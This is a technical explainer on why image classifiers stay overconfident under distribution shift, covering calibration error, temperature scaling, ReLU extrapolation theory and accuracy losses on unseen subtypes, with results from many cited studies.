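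Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration can worsen calibration under shift, most clearly in EVA. Temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption severities and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with the uncorrected model. Three more elaborate correction methods also worsened its calibration at these severities. For ConvNeXt, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. Recalibration still helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but worsened its calibration on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT benefited on both datasets.

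The researchers recommend ConvNeXt for uses that need reliable calibration, and suggest temperature scaling to correct its underconfidence. Their ImageNet-A result is a reason for caution about temperature scaling. Even so, recalibrated newer models had lower ECE than recalibrated older ones under severe shifts, so choosing a newer model still helped on ImageNet.

If recalibration on ordinary data changes the gap between confidence and accuracy by about the same amount before and after a shift, it helps after the shift only when the new gap has the same sign as the old one and is more than half its size. Otherwise the correction overshoots too far or pushes confidence in the wrong direction. An engineer can't check this from ordinary data alone, because the gap after the shift is unknown. More recent methods aim to correct confidence under shift. *TrustMix* (2026) reports the lowest or tied-for-lowest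 ECE on severely corrupted images.

### Outside ImageNet

The newer models' good calibration did not carry over well to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of their models on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT) on all four kinds of image, regardless of generation. The retraining datasets ranged from 780 to more than 109,000 images, all far smaller than the datasets used to train the original ImageNet models.

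The researchers tested the models on skin lesion images with 15 kinds of corruption. Some were ordinary distortions, and others imitated clinical problems, such as black corners or written characters on the picture. Calibration error rose along with classification error in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under shift on ImageNet. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four, so the newer design kept some of its advantage.

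Street scenes provide a second counterexample. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, by de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, tested models that label every pixel of a picture as road, pedestrian and so on. The models had learned from photographs of European cities, taken by day and mostly in good weather. The test images showed streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore, and scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness.

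The newer models lost much less accuracy than the ResNets. Between the European test scenes and the bad-weather scenes, the labelling error roughly doubled for the newer models and tripled for the ResNets. But expected calibration error (ECE) rose about fortyfold in every model. That factor is partly due to a very low starting point, since ECE can't exceed 1 and so can only grow fortyfold from 0.025 or less. The comparison between models doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the newer models were more accurate under shift but not correspondingly better calibrated. Temperature scaling fitted on the European scenes gave only marginal relative improvements in calibration on the other scenes.

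One of the segmentation models was a version of ConvNeXt, so the same basic design showed falling calibration error on corrupted ImageNet photographs and sharply rising calibration error on images of unfamiliar streets. Architecture alone can't explain both results, since the two versions differ in task and training.

Researchers disagree about what makes some models more robust. Minderer and colleagues point to architecture, partly because the amount of data used in pretraining (a first round of learning on a large general collection, before the model learns its final task) made little difference. When they pretrained one ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Hekler and colleagues instead credit training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of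 similar images, because the advantage disappeared when they applied the same architectures to images of skin lesions.

Neither argument settles the matter. The pretraining comparison used unshifted photographs, so it doesn't show whether more data helps after a shift. The ViT in the 2025 study was also pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, yet its calibration still got worse under shift. The six models differed in architecture, pretraining and final training, and Hekler and colleagues say separating these influences would take a much larger set of controlled experiments.

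The pretraining explanation also does not easily account for results on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models pretrained on Earth-observation images with general-purpose models on corrupted test images. The Earth-observation models had higher average calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, even though they had learned from similar images. Some of the datasets include wavelengths outside visible light, so the paper repeated the comparison on two datasets where every model received the same colour images. The Earth-observation models were still worse in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other. Pretraining on similar images is evidently not enough by itself to give better calibration, though the two groups of models may differ in other ways too.

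Severe shifts can still produce very large calibration errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) took models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on hand-drawn sketches of the same categories. Without correction, their ECE exceeded 0.55. An overconfident model with an ECE that high has an average confidence more than 55 percentage points above its accuracy, so it must be wrong on more than half the sketches. The ECE quartiles in the 2019 benchmark are all much lower.

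Models outside image classification may also have different calibration before a shift. *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?* examined five large general-purpose forecasting models and found no systematic tendency towards over- or underconfidence. By the arithmetic above, any increase in a calibrated model's confidence relative to its accuracy would raise its calibration error, because the model has no initial underconfidence to offset the increase.

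### What a change in ECE can hide

A signed version of ECE keeps the direction of the error, but positive and negative gaps can cancel, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 80% are right, and half at 0.6, of which 70% are right. Its signed error is zero, but its ECE is 0.10. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring overconfidence and underconfidence separately, which would give 0.05 for each in this example. Measuring them separately before and after a shift would reveal the cancellation in the newer ImageNet models.

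ECE can also change even if a model's confidence is no less accurate for any given input than before. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) gives an example in which the input *x* is a number between −1 and 1. The true probability of a "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, but the model always reports $1/(1+e^{-5x})$. At *x* = 0, both are 0.5. At *x* = 0.5, the true probability is 0.62 but the model reports 0.92. If most inputs move from around 0 to around 0.5, ECE rises sharply, although both formulas stay the same.

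In that case the model was already badly calibrated on some inputs, and the shift only made those inputs more common. They had been too rare in the original test data to affect the average. The result is just as bad for anyone relying on the confidence scores, but it shows that a low ECE on ordinary data depends partly on the mix of inputs in the test set.

Sampling error can also make calibration appear to change. Minderer and colleagues explain that ECE estimates are biased upward, because the measured accuracy in each bin differs from the true accuracy by chance and the formula counts every difference as an error. The bias is largest when accuracy is near 50%. With 100 predictions in a bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap between confidence and measured accuracy of about 1.7 points at 95% accuracy and about 4 points at 50%. A shift that lowers accuracy can therefore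 make calibration look slightly worse even if it hasn't changed.

This bias matters when differences between models are small. In Minderer and colleagues' plots of ResNet-based models, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models seemed better or worse calibrated. But the bias can't explain gaps of 20 or 30 points, because it is already small and shrinks further when the real gap is large.

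The most misleading fall in ECE comes from tests of a search-and-rescue robot. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two of the robot's vision models on computer-generated pictures of a disaster arena, then on photographs of the real arena. For the model that outlines objects and types of ground, ECE fell from 0.448 in simulation to 0.035 on the photographs, and accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%.

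These figures covered only the pixels that the model labelled, which were 6.0% of all pixels in simulation and 1.0% in the real photographs. The rest fell below its confidence threshold and did not affect the figures. The model had done well only on a few easy parts of each scene. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the labelled share alongside accuracy and ECE. Without it, a safety reviewer could approve a robot that leaves 99% of its camera image unlabelled.

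Temperature scaling failed badly on the same model. The model was overconfident in simulation, so the fitted temperature was very high, at 18.96. On the real photographs, its few labels were almost all correct, with confidence close to 100%. Dividing the logits by 18.96 lowered that confidence to roughly 34% and raised ECE from 0.035 to 0.642. The correction pushed towards underconfidence here, whereas in EVA it had pushed towards overconfidence. Both failures happened because the correction was applied to a gap between confidence and accuracy that no longer existed.

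The robot's other vision model had to classify every patch of ground, so it could not improve its score by abstaining. It was overconfident in both settings, with an ECE of 0.385 in simulation and 0.403 in reality. The temperature fitted in simulation cut the real-world ECE to 0.067. The small rise from simulation to reality is uncertain. When the researchers resampled whole photographs, the plausible range for the change was −0.022 to +0.059. The rise looks statistically reliable if each patch counts as an independent observation, but patches from the same photograph resemble one another. The test sets contained 52 simulated pictures and 72 real ones from a single arena, so neither model's result is strong evidence about other robots.

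### Which form of the claim still holds

Distribution shift sometimes lowers calibration error. Three image models had lower ECE on shifted ImageNet photographs than on ordinary ones, and the robot's segmentation model also improved by its own measure. For classifiers that cannot abstain, however, shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. Both the older and newer ImageNet models fit this pattern, though the change was much smaller in the newer ones, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

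Whether ECE then rises depends on the model's calibration before the shift. A model that was calibrated or overconfident gets worse, and temperature scaling on ordinary data is designed to make a model calibrated. A team that calibrates its classifier before release should therefore expect some overconfidence after a shift. The amount could range from a few points to more than 50, and neither the classifier's test accuracy nor its ECE on ordinary data determines it.

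Most of this evidence comes from degraded or visibly unusual pictures, such as blurred photographs, night scenes and sketches. Such pictures often lower a model's confidence, though not by enough to match the fall in accuracy. A sharp photograph of a subtype absent from the training data may lower confidence much less.

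## Why does confidence stay high on unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier computes its confidence from its logits, so confidence stays high on an unfamiliar input whenever one logit is much larger than the rest. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.953, and a gap of 9 gives 0.99988. Ordinary training tends to widen these gaps on familiar inputs and does nothing to narrow them on unfamiliar ones, where their size depends largely on how the network is built. For one common type of network, confidence provably approaches 1 far from the training data. In many experiments with images, however, confidence drops as the images become less familiar.

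### Loss keeps falling after the answers are right

Most classifiers learn by reducing their cross-entropy loss. The loss on one training example depends on the probability the network gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

Giving the correct answer a probability of 1 results in a loss of 0, and giving it a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.69. With two possible answers, if the correct answer's logit is higher by *m*, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is 0.127 for a gap of 2, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, further training can reduce the loss just by making the logits larger.

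Larger logits can do harm on new data because some of the answers are wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 test inputs, and every logit gap is 2.2. Its confidence is 0.90, which matches its accuracy, and its average test loss is 0.33. If more training widens every gap to 6, confidence rises to 0.998 and the loss on correctly classified training examples falls from 0.105 to 0.002. But the test loss nearly doubles, to 0.60, while accuracy stays at 90%.

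Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2017 when they tracked a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. They lowered the learning rate after 250 passes through the data, and test error and test loss both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network classified more accurately as its probabilities became less accurate.

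Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew as they made networks deeper or wider. It was higher in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages taken over groups of training examples, and lower with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well after accuracy had peaked, so engineers who tune the penalty only for accuracy will tend to set it too low for good calibration. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration. Their networks are also old, and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident on ordinary photographs, which shows that modern training does not always produce overconfidence.

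Training that enlarges the logits on familiar inputs can also enlarge them on unfamiliar ones, because the same weights process both. If training triples the last layer's weights and bias terms (constants that the layer adds for every input), every logit gap triples. An unfamiliar input with a gap of 1 and a confidence of 0.73 would then have a gap of 3 and a confidence of 0.95, even though the network had learned nothing new about such inputs.

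### Inputs that the training data never covered

The training loss is an average over the training examples. With unlimited data it would be

$$L = \int p(x)\,\ell(x)\,dx$$

where *p*(*x*) is how common the input *x* is in the training data and *ℓ*(*x*) is the network's expected loss on it. Wherever *p*(*x*) is zero, the network's output has no effect on *L*. Two networks could have the same training loss, yet one might give an unfamiliar photograph a confidence of 0.55 and the other 0.999. Which of them training produces depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the course of the optimisation.

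In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2020) attribute overconfident errors to the loss being "unregulated and unstable" where training data are absent. They trained image classifiers on some breeds, species or age groups and tested them on others. A classifier that told cats from dogs had an error rate of 1.6% on familiar breeds and 9.5% on unfamiliar ones, and its expected calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.078. When a classifier that labelled faces as male or female was at least 99% confident, it was 12 times more likely to be wrong about people from age groups missing from its training data.

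These errors alone do not show that the explanation is right, but two of Li and Hoiem's other results fit it. An ensemble of ten temperature-scaled networks cut ECE on unfamiliar breeds by 46%, compared with 23% for a single temperature-scaled network. If the training data determined the output for unfamiliar breeds, separately trained networks would agree about them, and averaging their predictions would change little.

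The second result comes from an attempt to lower confidence more for images that looked more novel. Li and Hoiem made the temperature depend on a novelty score:

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \times \text{novelty}(x)$$

Fitting the two constants on familiar images usually gave $T_1 = 0$, so the novelty score had no effect. When the fitting data also included unfamiliar faces, the method did better than ordinary temperature scaling or an ensemble fitted on the same mixture. The novelty score contained useful information, but familiar images gave no indication of how much to lower confidence for unfamiliar ones.

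The lack of training data explains why a network can be confident on unfamiliar inputs, but not why it often is. The training loss would be the same if the network gave every answer equal probability on those inputs.

### How a ReLU network extrapolates

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), almost always becomes extremely confident if its input is made large enough. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative.

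For any given input, each unit is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so every logit is a linear function of the input. If the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, the logits follow a different linear function. A network with *N* units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function.

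Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *α*, which for a photograph means making every pixel brighter in proportion. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it. A straight path that has left a region therefore can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit for answer *k* is

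$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$$

where $s_k$ is the logit's slope in this direction and $a_k$ is a constant. Let *t* be the answer with the steepest slope. Its probability is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq t} \exp\bigl(\alpha(s_k - s_t) + a_k - a_t\bigr)}$$

Every difference $s_k - s_t$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as *α* grows, and $p_t$ tends to 1.

In the simplest case, a classifier takes a single number *x* as input and chooses between two answers with logits 2*x* and −*x*. The gap between the logits is 3*x*, so for positive *x* the first answer's probability is $1/(1 + e^{-3x})$. That is 0.953 at *x* = 1, 0.9975 at *x* = 2 and 0.99988 at *x* = 3. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, the classifier would be most confident outside that range, where it had seen no examples.

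Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger inputs. With *T* = 10 the gap becomes 0.3*x*, and confidence reaches 0.953 at *x* = 10 and 0.99988 at *x* = 30. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because these answers have high confidence.

The theorem's one condition on the weights is that no two answers have identical rows in any region. An answer's row holds the weights that multiply the input to give its logit. If the two leading answers had identical rows, the gap between their logits would stay the same however far the input moved. For example, logits of 2*x* and 2*x* + 1 give a confidence of 0.73 at every *x*. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition unless its output were constant anyway. The theorem holds for "almost any" direction because two different rows can still give equal slopes in particular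 directions, though these are extremely rare.

### Photographs have a limited range

The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, and a photograph cannot get brighter without limit. The last region on the path might begin only at values outside that range.

Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images and looked for the smallest multiplier that gave 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images were invalid because some pixel values exceeded 1. After the researchers brought those values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Networks can therefore be highly confident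 on meaningless images within the normal range, although the researchers had altered these images to produce high confidence.

In the same paper, networks were trained specifically to give low confidence on noise. For CIFAR-10, this training raised the median multiplier from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence still appeared, but further out.

A radial basis function (RBF) network instead computes each logit by adding up bell-shaped contributions, each centred on a training example and close to zero far from it. Far from all the training data, every logit is near zero and the softmax gives each of *K* answers a probability of about 1/*K*. The table compares the linear example above with an RBF network whose logits are $4e^{-x^2}$ and 0.

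| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with logits 2*x* and −*x* | 0.953 | 0.9975 | 0.99988 |
| Confidence with logits $4e^{-x^2}$ and 0 | 0.813 | 0.518 | 0.500 |

Both classifiers could have learned from the same examples near zero, but their confidence at *x* = 3 differs because they are built from different functions. Hein and colleagues also proved a bound on how far an input must be from every training example before an RBF network's class probabilities are nearly equal. They called obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

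### Smoother units and normalised layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image models, often use a smoother unit called GELU, which Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover. A single GELU grows without limit in one direction and flattens out in the other, but a network can contain units facing both ways. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to compute $x^2$ from examples between −3 and 3. In 14 of them, the outputs grew without limit in both directions because the networks contained units facing both ways. The networks predicted numbers and had no softmax, but they show that smooth units do not by themselves keep a network's outputs small.

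Layer normalisation can limit the large logits that keep confidence high on unfamiliar inputs. It subtracts the mean from a layer's values and divides by their spread, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Making the values ten times larger therefore has no effect on the layers that follow. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between the top logit and every other one grows without limit, and concludes that networks with layer normalisation avoid the problem. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent it, because it uses averages from the training data, so a distant input can still produce very large values.

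Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reach a similar conclusion for idealised, infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps its average output within a finite bound for every input. The bound depends on how the network was trained, because other weights can fit the training data just as well and still give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

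However, limiting the logits does not guarantee low confidence. The theorem would not apply to a network whose logit gap could never exceed 9, but that network could still give a meaningless image a confidence of 0.99988.

### Predictions often drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that networks often become less confident as their inputs become less familiar. The networks' predictions drift towards the single prediction that would minimise the average training loss if it were given for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this prediction gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common categories, each gets a probability of 0.1.

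The tests covered eight datasets, including blurred and noisy photographs, sketches, household objects drawn in other styles, and skin images from another country. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant guess. The pattern also appeared in networks that predict a number along with a margin of uncertainty. Their margins widened, whereas they would have narrowed if the outputs had merely been shrinking towards zero.

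Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a mismatch between a layer's weights and its inputs. Each layer multiplies the features it receives (the numbers computed by the layer before) by its weights, then adds its bias terms. Training adapts the weights to the few patterns of features that familiar inputs produce. Suppose a layer has weights (3, 0). A familiar input with features (2, 0) gives 3 × 2 = 6. An unfamiliar input might have features (0.5, 1.94), which are just as large overall, but mostly because of the second feature, which is multiplied by 0, so the result is only 1.5. When this happens in layer after layer, the input has little influence left, and the bias terms largely determine the output.

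Measurements inside the networks supported this account. As the researchers rotated the images further or added more noise, the product of weights and features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions that the weights pick up. The output calculated from a late layer's bias terms alone was close to the best constant guess. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in small networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

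A drift towards the constant guess does not always lower a classifier's confidence. If 95% of a screening tool's training images came from healthy patients, its constant guess would be "healthy" with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues' datasets mostly had more balanced labels.

They also showed how to make the constant guess a cautious one. In their test, a network earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same category would average 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. A network trained to predict these points abstained more often as its inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct choice in its training examples.

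### How both results can be true

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to inputs that grow without limit in one direction. Kang and colleagues measured how networks respond when an image's content changes but its pixel values stay in the normal range. Both effects can occur in the same network.

Suppose the logit gap is *α* × *s*, where *α* is the magnitude of the input and *s* is the slope in its direction. At normal magnitude (*α* = 1), a familiar kind of image might have a slope of 3, which gives a confidence of 0.953. An unfamiliar image matches the weights poorly, so its slope might be only 0.3, which gives a confidence of 0.574. Kang and colleagues observed this drop. But because the slope is still positive, multiplying the unfamiliar input by 30 would raise the gap to 9 and the confidence to 0.99988, as the theorem predicts.

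Rocha and colleagues offer a different reconciliation, arguing that a classifier's output cannot diverge because the softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and that normalisation also bounds a network's internal values. The softmax bound does not help with confidence, since the theorem predicts a confidence close to 1, which the softmax allows. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the drift in networks without it.

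Confidence can also fall towards the constant guess without reaching it. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories, and 0.825 on smoothed random noise. Confidence fell, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but stayed far above 0.1, the constant guess for ten equally common categories. The network trained on handwritten digits came closer on noise, with a mean confidence of 0.463, but averaged 0.821 on handwritten letters.

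Falling confidence is therefore compatible with the overconfidence that researchers measure on corrupted photographs, where accuracy usually falls further.

### Strange inputs that increase confidence

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant guess. The first involved adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. On adversarial versions of handwritten digits, the network's internal features grew larger, possibly because the alterations had aligned those features with the network's weights.

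The second case was accidental and involved a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant guess when the faces were blurred, but when the researchers added speckled noise instead, the features grew and the predicted ages went up. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles, and so treated the speckles as signs of age.

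Both cases suggest that an input's strangeness to a person matters less than whether it contains the patterns that the network's weights respond to. If a strange image lacks those patterns, the features shrink and the prediction moves towards the constant. An image with many of those patterns can instead make the features grow, and a classifier could then be more confident than it is on ordinary images. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when a given shift will move predictions towards the constant, or how far.

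### Evidence from transformers

The only transformer in Kang and colleagues' main tests was DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to rate Amazon reviews. To make the shift stronger, they kept only the reviews it rated wrongly. A model's wrong answers often have lower confidence even on familiar data, so some of the apparent drift may come from this selection rather than the change of reviewers.

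The transformers in Hekler and colleagues' tests on corrupted photographs also usually lost confidence, as the drift would lead us to expect. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which covers image transformers such as SwinV2 and ViT, raises doubts about the mechanism. It reports that natural photographs from outside a model's training categories tended to produce larger features than ImageNet photographs did. This doesn't rule out the drift, because large features can still point in directions that the next layer's weights ignore. But it does mean that unfamiliar inputs don't always produce smaller features.

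The drift can also come and go during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) followed small transformers that learned to predict a number from a series of examples. On inputs more than about 32 times the scale used in training, the predictions at first moved closer to the best guess that ignores the examples. Between roughly 75,000 and 130,000 training steps, they moved away from it again, and accuracy worsened on inputs more than about three times the training scale. Whether the network appears to revert to a constant therefore depends on when training stops.

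*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why some transformers might treat all distant inputs alike. These transformers receive a whole table of labelled examples together with the new case to classify, and a mechanism called attention sets how much weight each example gets. According to the argument, when a new case lies far from every example, the weights barely depend on the case, so all distant cases produce nearly the same internal features and nearly the same prediction. The paper acknowledges that this collapse can fail to occur, with distant cases spreading out in directions that familiar cases never use. Even a complete collapse would not guarantee low confidence, because the shared prediction could be a confident one.

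## Which changes lower accuracy but barely lower confidence?

Subtype shift, in which a normal-looking photograph shows a new variety of a known category, can lower a classifier's accuracy much more than its confidence. In tests by Su and colleagues, it lowered image classifiers' accuracy by up to 40 points but their confidence by at most 16. Image damage that lowered accuracy by the same amount lowered confidence considerably more.

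### Training on some subtypes and testing on others

The design comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which uses ImageNet to test networks on unfamiliar subtypes. It groups ImageNet's narrow classes into broad categories, then randomly splits each category's classes between a training set and a test set. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Both sets come from ImageNet, so differences in how the photographs were collected are unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy.

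Santurkar and colleagues also checked that the unfamiliar subtypes visibly belong to their categories. They showed people pictures from two unnamed categories, then asked them to sort pictures of new subtypes into the same two groups. People were only slightly less accurate on new subtypes than on familiar ones, while most networks' accuracy fell by more than 30%. The networks had a harder task, because they chose among 13 to 30 categories instead of two.

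Su and colleagues used two of the BREEDS tasks, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, in which each category has two subtypes for training ("seen") and two for testing only ("unseen"). They added three other datasets:

- ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories, with 383 seen subtypes and 3,872 unseen ones from a larger version of ImageNet.
- iNaturalist contains photographs of living things. The categories are 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species seen and 3,427 unseen.
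- CIFAR-100 has 20 categories of small images, with 60 subtypes seen and 40 unseen.

The researchers trained five kinds of network, from the 2012 model AlexNet to ViT and ConvNeXt, but only the two smallest on CIFAR-100. Every network started from random weights and learned to name an image's broad category, with no images of the unseen subtypes in its training data.

Three gaps summarise each result, with *s* for seen subtypes and *u* for unseen ones:

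$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{acc}_s - \text{acc}_u, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = \text{conf}_s - \text{conf}_u, \qquad \Delta_{\text{cal}} = \text{ECE}_u - \text{ECE}_s$$

When a model is overconfident throughout, so that ECE is mean confidence minus accuracy, the gaps are related by

$$\Delta_{\text{cal}} = \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}}$$

so calibration error grows by whatever part of the accuracy loss confidence fails to match. This held closely for all the networks. The table gives results for ResNet-50, or for the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy, confidence and ECE are in percentage points, and the AUROC is for telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence.

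| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 0.931 → 0.783 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 0.928 → 0.748 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 0.917 → 0.757 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 0.895 → 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 | 0.894 → 0.733 |

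On ImageNet-25, the network's mean confidence on images of unseen subtypes was 82.3%, which implies 177 errors per 1,000 images, but it made 393. Across all the networks, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on ImageNet-25, the BREEDS tasks and CIFAR-100, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. AUROC also fell, so confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

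Confidence did drop somewhat on unseen subtypes. On ImageNet-25, 80% of predictions for seen subtypes were in the top confidence bin, above about 0.93, compared with 50% for unseen subtypes. Someone comparing the two test sets would notice the difference, but if only a few of a camera's photographs showed new species, the overall distribution of confidence would hardly change.

Newer designs did no better. ConvNeXt was underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs in Hekler and colleagues' tests, but here it was overconfident even on seen subtypes. On ImageNet-25, it had 95.4% confidence and 91.3% accuracy on seen subtypes, and 86.7% confidence and 61.3% accuracy on unseen ones. Calibration error rose most in ViT on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and in ConvNeXt on Nonliving-26.

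In earlier work by Li and Hoiem, a cat-and-dog classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) rose almost as much as its error rate on unfamiliar breeds. If the classifier was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by only about one percentage point.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, measured the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the BREEDS tasks. They tested familiar and new subtypes, under image corruptions and natural changes in the photographs. On Living-17, the average gap after temperature scaling was 10.5 points for familiar subtypes and 26.1 for new ones. On Nonliving-26, it was 16.1 and 29.9. These figures alone can't show that new subtypes have a distinct effect, because a shift that lowers accuracy more will usually leave a larger gap.

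### Unfamiliar content and visible damage at equal cost

To compare corruptions fairly with unseen subtypes, Su and colleagues matched them on accuracy loss. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the test images of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to the point where ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. Suppose blur lowers accuracy by 25 points and confidence by 15 at one severity, and accuracy by 35 and confidence by 21 at the next. If unseen subtypes lowered accuracy by 30 points, the estimated loss of confidence under blur would be 18 points.

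They then averaged over all the corruptions whose five severities spanned the required loss.

| Dataset | Confidence lost to new subtypes | Confidence lost to corruption | Corruptions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 14 |
| Living-17 | 8.9 | 19.0 | 11 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.2 | 23.1 | 11 |
| iNaturalist | 3.8 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Average | 9.9 | 17.3 | |

For the same loss of accuracy, corruption lowered confidence more on every dataset. The iNaturalist comparison is the weakest, because most corruptions lowered accuracy too much even at their mildest. This comparison covers only ResNet-50.

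Corruption still made the network overconfident. On ImageNet-25, it lowered accuracy by about 30 points but confidence by only 18.6, which added more than 11 points of overconfidence. New subtypes added about 19 points. Confidence therefore gives too little warning of the lost accuracy under both kinds of shift, and less under new subtypes.

Kang and colleagues found that predictions drifted towards a constant guess in tests that included Living-17 and Nonliving-26. Confidence fell in every network Su and colleagues tested, which matches the direction of that drift. Living-17 has 17 equally common categories, so the constant guess has a confidence of 5.9%, and random guessing would have an accuracy of 5.9%. ResNet-50's confidence on Living-17 fell from 93.4% to 84.4%, about a tenth of the way to 5.9%, while its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, nearly two-fifths of the way.

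### Categories with few known subtypes

The averages hide large differences between categories. On ImageNet-25, ResNet-50 learned "dog" from 117 subtypes, and its accuracy on unseen subtypes was 96.0%, with an ECE of 2.2 points. It learned "big cat" from only three, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% on those to 5.3% on unseen subtypes. ECE on the unseen subtypes was 80.6 points, so mean confidence was still about 86%. The model may have classified many of these images as "cat", which is a separate category.

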